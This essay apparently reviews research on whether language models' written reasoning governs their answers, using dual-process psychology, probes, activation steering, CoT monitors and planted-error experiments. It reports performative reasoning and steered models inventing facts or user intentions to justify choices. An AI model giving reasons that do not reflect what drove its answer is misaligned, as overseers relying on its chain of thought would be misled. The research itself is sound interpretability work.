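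In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared prompts that included or excluded a concept with a baseline that didn't mention it. For example, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment with an instruction to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or no instruction about bears. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity detected the concept most strongly under the instruction to include it, less strongly under the instruction to avoid it, and much less in the baseline. The model never used a forbidden word, although such words appeared in 10% of baseline texts. The texts written under the instruction to avoid the concept were still slightly closer to it in meaning than the baseline texts, by 0.012 on a similarity score. The concept seems to have stayed partly active even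 though the model followed the instruction not to mention it.

The counterpart to practice is training a model to answer directly questions that it, or another model, once had to reason through. Ziabari and colleagues cite several projects that do this to save computation. After such training, the question alone should bring up the answer, as 7 × 8 brings up 56 in an adult. Strack and Deutsch would expect the training to help only with questions like those it included. The letter-counting result is consistent with this, since models without reasoning struggled most with words they could not have seen before.

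Intending, the process that brings a decision back to mind when the time comes to act on it, matters in long tasks. *TriggerBench* (2026) places a constraint early in a conversation and tests whether a model acts on it when it becomes relevant. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy and much later ask for a dessert recipe. When asked directly about the constraint, GPT-4o, now an old model, recalled it at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Without that question, it acted on the constraint more than 90% of the time in the shortest conversations and less than 40% in the longest. The information was still available, but the model did not reliably retrieve it unless asked about it.

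Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found something similar within single answers. He gave three models a formatting rule and then added other work to the prompt. When the extra work was five arithmetic problems, compliance fell by 17 to 20 points. Rules that apply only at the end, such as closing with a set phrase, were affected most. Stating the rule prominently and repeating a reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to 90% or more. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more permanent remedy, a separate memory that stores intentions and uses cues to trigger their consideration, which improved performance on delayed tasks. The fact that engineers had to add this memory suggests that models have only a weak form of intention on their own.

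A counterpart to arousal is much harder to find in a language model. In people, high arousal strengthens well-practised responses at the expense of reflection. Developers can make a model's most probable response more dominant by lowering its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. But a lower temperature makes word choice less random in the reasoning as well as in the answer, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

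It is doubtful for a similar reason that language models have a general orientation towards approach or avoidance. Cheerful text in a prompt may well make cheerful continuations more likely, but Strack and Deutsch mean a broader state that a movement such as nodding can set off and that then affects unrelated behaviour. A model might have such a state, but a change of tone would not be enough to show it.

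Language models have no counterpart to bodily deprivation. Someone can write in a prompt that the model is hungry, but the theory requires a history of eating that relieved felt hunger, and the model has none. In the theory, deprivation is the main way an impulse can grow stronger while the situation and the person's capacity stay the same. For an impulse to grow stronger in a model, someone has to change the prompt or the weights.

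### Five predictions

The counterparts that hold up imply several predictions about language models. Strack and Deutsch don't make them, and none of the studies above set out to test them together. A little invented arithmetic shows the idea. Suppose a model must choose between the answer a heuristic favours and the answer its reasoning supports, and that the two influences simply subtract:

log p(heuristic answer) − log p(reasoned answer) = h − r

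Here h is how strongly the association favours the heuristic answer, and r is how strongly the reasoning opposes it. With r = 4 and h = 2.2, the lean Li and colleagues found in one model on the car-wash question, the model has a 14% chance of giving the heuristic answer. If a tight limit on reasoning reduces r to 1, the chance rises to 77%. If r stays at 4 but a stronger association raises h to 5, the chance is 73%, so the association overrides the reasoning in most runs.

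1. *Less room for reasoning strengthens heuristics.* As researchers shorten the chain of thought, answers should move towards whatever the surface feature favours. A mere rise in errors would not count, because a model that runs out of room may just guess. For the same reason, the results of Gong and colleagues don't refute the prediction, since they measured accuracy. They do contain a warning. Their reasoning models improved markedly on some questions once the multiple-choice options were gone, apparently because much of the reasoning had consisted of matching the options to the story. Longer reasoning can follow a shortcut of its own.

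2. *Frequent pairings resist reasoning most.* The strength of an association depends on how often its parts have occurred together, so it should take more reasoning to overcome a pairing that is common in the training text than a rare one. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) offers indirect support. It scores each token in a chain of thought by how far it appears to come from memorised text, and finds that high-scoring tokens are more likely to be the mistaken ones. But those mistakes occur in the reasoning itself. If an association corrupts the chain of thought, the answer will agree with it, and there will be no override to see.

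3. *Forbidden content leaks when reasoning is short.* If applying a "don't" takes capacity, a model with little room to reason should let more of the forbidden material through. Mittal's results count against a simple version of this, because rules against using certain words survived the added work almost untouched. He suggests that such a rule gets a fresh chance to take effect at every token, while a rule about the ending gets only one. A leak of related ideas, like the one Ramnauth and Scassellati measured, remains possible. None of these studies varied the length of the reasoning.

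4. *Decisions made early in a long task lose their hold later.* The model should still be able to state the decision when asked, or else it has simply lost the information. The *TriggerBench* result has this form. It may have little to do with impulses, though. The person who walks past the postbox with a letter in their bag has not given in to a temptation, and a model that ignores a nut allergy may not have either. An impulse is a better explanation if the lapses favour a habitual answer.

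5. *Override is commonest when a strong association opposes a decision.* Neither a strong association nor a firm conclusion should produce overrides by itself, since the two may favour the same answer. The prediction fails if overrides are equally common whatever the association favours. It concerns the gap that most resembles akrasia, so the comparison with people depends on it more than on the other four.

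### The one-network objection

The obvious objection to this view is that the same weights produce a language model's reasoning and its answer, by the same procedure, one token at a time. A person's impulses and decisions arise from different kinds of operation, whereas a model's "deliberation" looks like more of the same prediction. There seems to be no second system for a heuristic to compete with.

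Strack and Deutsch reply that both systems can run on one network of neurons. They place the difference at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system computes rather than the procedure it uses or the physical machinery that carries the procedure out. A laptop can similarly run two different programs, such as a chess program and a spreadsheet, on one processor. On this view, a language model's single network doesn't rule out two systems either.

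This shows only that two systems are possible. A defender of the view also needs evidence that written reasoning operates on propositions while the no-reasoning answer relies on associations, and the work on negation makes that hard to show. In the theory, only the reflective system can apply a "not", yet Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, avoided the forbidden word every time. So much of what Strack and Deutsch call reflective seems to happen inside the network before it writes anything, and a no-reasoning answer may be closer to a person's quick judgement than to an impulse.

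Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection about people in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They model people as if they had a language model in their heads. The same weights produce both fast judgement, which is a short chain of thought, and deliberation, which is a long one. Mental load, such as rehearsing digits, keeps interrupting the long chain, while habits stored in the weights need only a short one. The model reproduces much of what Strack and Deutsch set out to explain, but Leibo and colleagues regard deliberation as a learned habit for settling on one answer when several seem likely, "not the action of a separate 'system 2'".

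Leibo and colleagues hold that enough repetition can make a whole strategy automatic, including a rule of logic, whereas Strack and Deutsch hold that only the strategy's practised results become automatic. Researchers could test this by training a language model to solve one type of problem without reasoning, then giving it unfamiliar problems that require the same rule. If it solved them as well as the familiar ones, that would support Leibo and colleagues' account. Models without reasoning had trouble with made-up words, which is weak evidence for Strack and Deutsch's account.

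A defender of the mapping can also drop the claim that there are two systems and argue only that learned associations and written conclusions are separate influences on the same output, and that researchers can vary one without the other. The five predictions require only this weaker claim. This makes them less distinctive, because Leibo and colleagues also expect load to disrupt long chains of thought and habits in the weights to prevail over explicit rules when the two conflict. If the predictions succeeded, they would be evidence against the view that a model's answer is fixed before it starts to reason, but little evidence that Strack and Deutsch's division correctly describes what happens inside the model.

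## The view that models decide first and write reasons afterwards

If a model's answer is already fixed when it starts to write its reasoning, the reasoning can't compete with a heuristic to determine the answer. The chain of thought would then resemble the explanation a person gives when asked why they did something. Psychologists have doubted such explanations for about fifty years.

### Reasons that people compose after a choice

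In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

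Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by relying on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing how they made it. Under such a theory, quality is a more plausible cause than position. The theory may happen to be right, so an accurate report doesn't show that the person observed the cause.

Another experiment supports this proposal more directly. Students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted much the same effect, so those who had read the description probably weren't reporting anything that only they could know.

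Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't be used to estimate how often everyday explanations fail. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the stocking study confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper may know that they compared the fabrics without knowing why the last one seemed better. Position influenced the shoppers' choices without their saying so, but the study doesn't establish that the choice came before the reasons.

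Experiments on "choice blindness" come closer, because they elicit reasons for a choice the person never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Some participants had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of those six, he used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

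Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they reported in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Three raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, scored the reasons for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given for real and swapped choices. Some participants said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. Others gave reasons that only fitted their original choice, such as a smile, while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling.

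*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method can identify individual reasons that must be false, whereas the stocking study shows only that position influenced the group. But because the swap happened after the choice, the result shows that people can compose a convincing reason to fit a choice, and leaves open whether they compose their ordinary reasons in the same way. Johansson and colleagues call the claim that they do a "radical reading" of their result.

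Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, makes the broader claim that a quick intuition produces a moral judgement, and that the person then reasons like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. His example is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately call it wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding and emotional harm, which the story rules out, and many end by saying that they can't explain it but know it's wrong.

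Haidt supports his account with interviews about offensive but harmless acts, in which people's feelings predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. But a participant might not have believed the story's statement that nobody was hurt, in which case the first reason they gave may have been a real one. Haidt presents his account as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. He allows that people occasionally reason their way to a verdict against their intuition, and that other people's arguments can change what they find intuitive.

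Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer a possible explanation for this in *Why do humans reason?*. They argue that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments intended to persuade, so people naturally look for arguments that support conclusions they already hold. But they also think that people who expect to defend a decision tend to favour options that are easy to justify. In those cases reasoning does change the choice, though not always for the better.

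Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, extend this theory to language models, which they describe as "the justificatory side of reason" without the evaluation that normally constrains it. Their argument is conceptual, and one difficulty for it is that some training rewards answers for passing a check, so a persuasive chain of thought does not earn that reward if the answer is wrong.

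### A contest that never takes place

In Strack and Deutsch's model, a dieter who decides against dessert may still eat it on impulse. On the view that choices come first, the dieter has already chosen the dessert by intuition and then thinks of a reason, such as that it's a special occasion. Reflection doesn't conflict with intuition in this second account, because it never supported a different choice.

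The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions. If reasons come after the choice, mental load should make them shorter or clumsier but leave the choice as it was, and extra time should produce a better defence of the same choice. Stated reasons should nearly always agree with behaviour, so overrides should be rare. A language model should usually give the same answer with or without reasoning, and shortening its chain of thought should not push its answers towards a heuristic. These predictions are inferred from a strong form of the view, in which reasoning has no effect on the choice, and none of the psychologists above holds it quite that strongly.

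### How researchers read and change a network's internal state

A researcher can examine a network before it writes any reasoning. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A *linear probe* is a simple formula for predicting something from those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−w·x</sup>)

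Here x is the activation and w is the list of weights. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from many prompts, label each with what the model went on to do, fit the formula to those labels, and test it on other prompts. A common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case with one label higher than a random case with the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

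Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.4 and 1.2, and the probe's weights were 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which gives a 40% probability that the model will, for example, look something up.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. *Activation steering* tests this by changing the activation. Researchers average the activations that preceded one choice and subtract the average of those that preceded the other. They add the resulting vector v to the activation h while the model runs:

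h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v is (1, −0.5) and α is 2, the invented activation becomes (2.4, 0.2) and the probe now gives 99%. The experiment then checks whether the model actually looks something up.

### Choices decoded before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to the choice of whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service). They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of prompts, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched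 more than 80% of the time.

Steering flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The table gives the rates at the strongest setting, each measured on 100 prompts that the researchers had not used to build the probe or the steering vector.

| Model and prompts | Reasoning | Flipped to no tool call | Flipped to a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
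| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

The reasoning often changed to fit the new choice. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play songs. With steering towards a tool call, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100.

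Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the flips to a tool call, and judged that the reasoning had invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53 of them. They also agreed on 27 flips away from a tool call, but 18 of these mainly showed longer and more hesitant reasoning. For example, when a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote almost three times as much as before, expressed doubt about whether the city name needed a state, and then asked for more details. This looks more like reasoning that led to a different choice than a defence of one already made.

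Cox and colleagues had found similar patterns in five small models not trained as reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. On most tasks, a probe applied before the model began reasoning predicted its answer with a score above 0.9, though on logic puzzles the scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. After steering changed its answer, one model supported the new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

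Such coherent rationalisations were in the minority, however. In a random sample of 200 responses that steering had made wrong, a language model judged that 47 used false statements that supported the answer, 40 used true statements that didn't support it, and 108 used false statements that didn't support it. A model that could compose good reasons for any answer should have produced more responses of the first kind.

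*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied only the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres. Qwen3-8B was tested with reasoning on and off and with five different sets of background instructions. Across 210 responses, it recommended walking 194 times, recommended driving 10 times, and made no clear recommendation six times. Most of the apparent improvement from reasoning came from responses that had reached a 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. With 4,096 tokens, the model still recommended walking in at least 85% of the sampled responses under every set of instructions.

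Jo looked for an earlier commitment with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions in words about another network's activations. He took readings from 22 of the responses. Just before the recommendation, the oracle indicated "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking. It did so in 4 of 23 readings on unrelated texts, so the result is unlikely to be just a bias toward the word.

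This is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Where a response began with a chain of thought, the reading just before the recommendation was taken after the reasoning. At the start of the response, the oracle indicated "walk" in only 6 of the 16 cases, and the rise between those two points was not statistically significant. The oracle was also very sensitive to wording. When Jo asked it an open question about what answer the model would give, it was right in 2 of 16 cases, even with activations from the answer itself. When he asked whether the model would say walk or drive, it was right in 11. Jo calls the internal evidence preliminary and lists further limits, including the use of one model, one question, one layer and a non-random selection of responses.

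### Whether an early leaning is a decision

A probe can predict a model's choice before the model has made it. If a user asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the model will call the tool. The model's activations also carry information about the prompt, so a probe may succeed by detecting that a suitable tool is available. The model's decision to call the tool could still depend on its reasoning.

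The activation may also contain something closer to a prior, a starting estimate that later evidence can change. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probe results are consistent with this, since the early reading did not match the late one in up to a fifth of cases.

Cox and colleagues tested how firmly models held their early answers. When they replaced the chain of thought with dots, the answer changed in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they swapped in a chain supporting the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima. The models therefore didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers on that task, but they often followed it when it disagreed. Cox and colleagues say the models hold the early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can overturn it.

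In Jo's smallest group of responses, the oracle indicated "walk" just before the recommendation in five of the six that went on to recommend driving. If those readings are right, the leaning towards walking wasn't a fixed decision, because the model then wrote the opposite. Jo suggests that walking is the default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it, which fits the finding that nine of the ten correct recommendations in the whole study came with reasoning on. On this account, deliberation competes with an early leaning, which could play the part of the impulse in Strack and Deutsch's model. Finding such a leaning therefore doesn't favour the view that reasons come afterwards, because both views allow for one and they differ over whether reasoning can change it.

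In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of thought off after each sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. In three reasoning models, confidence typically jumped at a single sentence, after which the answer hardly changed. The jump came 13% to 23% of the way through the chain for one model and 43% to 68% for another. In many chains, the model made one or more confident guesses before the jump and later abandoned them.

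The text before the jump clearly affected the answer. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 61% of runs when the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in that text, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after the jump. Yet the later text was full of apparent hesitation and rechecking. So a model can reach its answer by reasoning and then go on writing deliberation that no longer affects it. Scalena and colleagues included only chains in which reasoning had substantially improved on the immediate answer, which excludes the cases most favourable to the view that models decide first. Their results therefore show that this view is not always true, but they can't show how often it is true.

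A model's errors give a rough idea of how early it can settle on an answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines the wrong answers Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave, after reasoning, to multiple-choice questions about pictures. In 33.8% of these cases, the wrong option took a lasting lead by the midpoint of the reasoning chain, and in the rest it did so later. How often models commit early also seems to depend on how hard the task is.

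Researchers in such studies apply the label "commitment" in retrospect. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines it as the point when a model's preference for its eventual answer becomes stable, and does not claim that this preference controls the answer. A preference that stayed stable through one chain of thought might have changed in response to a better argument.

### The reply from steering

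Proponents can use the steering results to answer the objection about prediction. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both derived their steering vectors from activations that preceded any reasoning, and adding those vectors changed what the models did. Esakkiraja et al. also tried a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no choices. So the early activations seem to contain something that can influence the choice, not just a record of the prompt. The cases in which a model stated true premises and then gave an answer they didn't support are further evidence, because the reasoning can't have produced the new answer.

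The reply is weaker than it may seem, because in both experiments the researchers kept adding the vector as the model wrote, including at the answer. The vector may have changed the answer directly, or it may have distorted the reasoning, which then led to the answer. If a model writes that Messi plays basketball and concludes that a sentence about his free throw is plausible, the false statement could well have helped cause the conclusion. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a change to an early belief from a direct effect on the answer, and suggest removing the vector before the answer begins.

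Esakkiraja and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the reasoning influences the choice. If a chain of thought only justified a decision already made, steering should work about as well without one. At the strongest setting, steering flipped fewer of Qwen3-4B's choices with reasoning off in all four comparisons, and in one of them the rate fell from 62% to 29%. The reasoning may have carried the effect of steering through to the choice, or longer responses may just have given the vector more tokens to act on. In either case the effect built up while the model was writing, which counts somewhat against the claim that the choice was complete beforehand, though Esakkiraja and colleagues don't draw this inference.

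Results from GPT-OSS-20B are harder to interpret. When Cox and colleagues steered this reasoning model, they changed hardly any more answers than a random push did, even on the task where their probe worked well. They suspect that training has made reasoning models depend more on what they write. But Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which routes each token through only some parts of the network, calls for a different technique. Steering may therefore have had little effect because the method was unsuited to the model.

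Steering experiments share a limitation with the swapped-photograph experiments. In both, an experimenter imposes a choice and finds that plausible reasons often follow. This is good evidence that people and models can produce reasons after the fact, but it doesn't show how often they do so when nobody interferes.

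## The view that task demands and training decide whether stated reasoning governs the answer

How often a model justifies a choice it has already made may depend on the question and on how developers trained the model. When a model can answer without intermediate steps, the reasoning it writes can be almost anything plausible. But a model can do only so much computation for a single token, so when a question takes many steps, it has to do some of them in the text. On this view, stated reasoning governs the answer when the model can't reach it otherwise, but whether the text also discloses what influenced the answer depends on what training rewarded.

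This view is compatible with both of the others. Reasons would tend to come after the choice on questions a model can answer immediately, while on harder questions the chain of thought could change the answer and compete with a heuristic. Three studies from 2026 compare these two cases, each with a different method.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They used a probe that combines the network's activations from many tokens, because a simple linear probe did little better than guessing. They also cut the chain off and forced the model to choose an option. Finally, they gave the text so far to a monitor, a second language model that had to name the answer the text had reached or reply that there wasn't one yet. If the probe and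 the forced answer predict the final answer correctly long before the monitor does, the model is writing as though it were undecided after it has settled on an answer. The paper calls this performative reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, two large open models, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

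To put a number on the difference, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain:

gap = |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

Suppose that over one stretch of text the monitor's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while the probe's rises from 90% to 91%. The text reveals much about the answer, but writing it barely helps the model, so the gap is large. A gap near zero means both accuracies rise together.

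| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap differs sharply between easy and hard questions for DeepSeek-R1, but much less for GPT-OSS-120B, whose gap on the hard questions is still about half its gap on the easy ones. The measure also misses any constant lead the probe has over the monitor. If the probe were 20 points ahead throughout, the gap would be zero, so a score of 0.012 doesn't mean that the text included everything the model had worked out.

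Performative and useful reasoning both occur within MMLU. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted one option with more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first predicted the answer that is correct for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

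Hesitation in the text is also somewhat related to the probe's confidence. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations were less than half as common per step in those responses as in the rest. They still occurred, though, and their function is unclear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to precede one. This pattern changed when the researchers counted over a different number of steps.

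Even on hard questions, where the reasoning was necessary, much of the text came after the answer was available. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80%, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and used about half as many tokens.

### Planting an error in the reasoning

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning shows whether it needs the rest. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests whether a model follows its reasoning when the reasoning is wrong. The researchers take a question that the model has answered correctly in at least three steps, alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue.

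In the paper's example, someone has five apples and buys three more, and the model writes that the total is 5 + 3 = 8. The researchers change the 3 to a 7, so the step now reads 5 + 7 = 12. The model may then answer 8 without mentioning the change, answer 8 after noting that the problem gives three apples, not seven, or answer 12. Only in the last case has the written step determined the answer. The original question is still in the input, so the model can get the right number from there.

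The researchers did this about 21,000 times with Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024 that was not trained as a reasoning model. They used school word problems (GSM8K), MMLU, and a set of logic, counting and language tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. They then repeated the experiment with two other small models. Each cell in the table shows the share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on that set in brackets.

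| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma followed more errors on the sets that were harder for it, but the kind of error planted also differed between sets. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and operations, while on the other two they inserted false statements, such as a claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy. They therefore tested each kind of error on both easy and hard arithmetic. False statements carried through to the answer in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K and 18.6% on multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Changed numbers carried through in 3.9% and 64.5% of cases, respectively.

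Difficulty mattered for both kinds of error, but far more for changed numbers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* attributes 98.8% of the variation that its statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. Those figures pool all the tests, so they obscure the 46-point difference that the kind of error made on the hard arithmetic alone.

The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people relabelled a random sample by hand and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. They also found rates of 15% on MMLU and zero on GSM8K, so the three benchmarks stay in the same order, but the gap between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU is smaller. Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence because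 the format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of planted errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, followed fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K. The paper treats this as an exception to the difficulty pattern. But the paper defines difficulty by a model's own accuracy, and this model was also more accurate on MMLU, so by that definition the pattern holds for all three models.

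Accuracy does not explain the differences *between* models, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed only 5.1% of planted errors on a set where it got 38.5% of questions right, while Llama followed 65.5% on one where it got 40.1% right. The reason may be training that rewards self-checking, as the paper suggests. A simpler possible explanation is that the DeepSeek model had already found the answer, since the researchers planted its errors in the steps it writes after its thinking has ended. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether its actual reasoning governs its answer.

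### Where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues, who cut chains off after every sentence to see when the answer stops changing, disagree about the importance of difficulty. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the model's confidence in its current answer after sentence i. They look for the sentence with the largest rise:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i−1</sub>

When GPT-OSS-20B worked on competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The sentence where this rise occurs is called the commitment boundary. How early the boundary came depended more on the model family than on how hard the task was.

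The disagreement with Boppana and colleagues may come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues used competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, and they dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* found the largest gaps on such questions. Without them, the remaining variation in difficulty may be too small to matter much, and differences between models stand out.

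The remaining reasoning still showed signs of difficulty. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics, chains of reasoning with a confident guess that the model later abandoned averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. The model also tended to make the same abandoned guesses when it attempted a question again, which suggests that something in the question prompts them. Reasoning that overcomes a recurrent wrong guess is close to the evidence required to support the competition view, but nobody has shown that these guesses come from learned associations.

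The text after the boundary can still affect the answer. When the researchers removed it, the answer stayed the same. But when they altered half the numbers in it, GPT-OSS-20B's answer on a harder mathematics set changed in 28% of runs, compared with 73% when they altered half the numbers before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues add that later text could have uses their method can't detect, such as supporting a follow-up question.

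All three studies use models with public weights, because the probes and controlled continuations require access to the network or its raw reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested no model with more than nine billion weights, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from 2025. Model size probably affects the results. In *Reasoning Theater*, the largest DeepSeek model's answers to MMLU questions were predictable almost from the start, while early predictions of a 1.5-billion-weight version's answers were near chance. If that trend continues, the strongest current models will answer many of these "hard" questions without needing to reason in writing, and the reasoning they write for them will have less effect on their answers.

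### Difficulty, capacity and practice

The evidence suggests that a language model's stated reasoning affects its answers least on easy questions. Strack and Deutsch's theory might lead a reader to expect the reverse, because they hold that impulses prevail when mental capacity is scarce, and hard questions demand more capacity than easy ones.

This apparent failure does not refute the prediction, because a hard question does not take capacity away. The dieter's phone call occupies working memory needed for the decision, whereas a physics question requires more steps, which the models in these experiments had room to write. The researchers varied how much reasoning the questions required, but not how much the models could do. To test the effect of scarce capacity, they would have to keep the question the same and limit the space for reasoning.

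The theory also predicts that stated reasoning will have little effect on answers to easy questions, because practice makes the written steps unnecessary. An adult who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 would still say 56 if handed a written addition of eights with a mistake in the third line. For 17 × 8, they would have to work on paper, and a slip in one line would end up in the total. Gemma's results show the same pattern, with planted errors having little effect on school problems and a large effect on hard arithmetic.

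So evidence about task difficulty alone can't refute the reflective-impulsive model. It also does little to confirm the model, because even a system with a single kind of processing would behave this way if it wrote out steps only when it needed them.

The comparison with practice is harder to sustain in detail. In Strack and Deutsch's theory, practice makes only particular results automatic. Each sum in a school problem may be a practised result, but the problem combines them in a new way. When Gemma ignores a planted number and still reaches the right total, it seems to have carried out the procedure without relying on the written step. That fits better with Leibo and colleagues' claim that whole strategies can become automatic. The inference is shaky, because GSM8K is an old public test and the model may have seen some of its problems, or it may have recovered the right number by rereading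 the question.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of difficulty. Some questions are hard because they take many steps. Others, like many in global facts, are hard because the model hasn't reliably learned the fact and can't work it out. A model that follows a planted error on such a question may be accepting a confident statement because it has no better answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* acknowledges that a subject's difficulty may partly reflect how often it appeared in the training data. If so, the contrast between psychology and global facts somewhat supports the prediction that frequent pairings are the hardest for reasoning to override, although the paper did not measure frequency.

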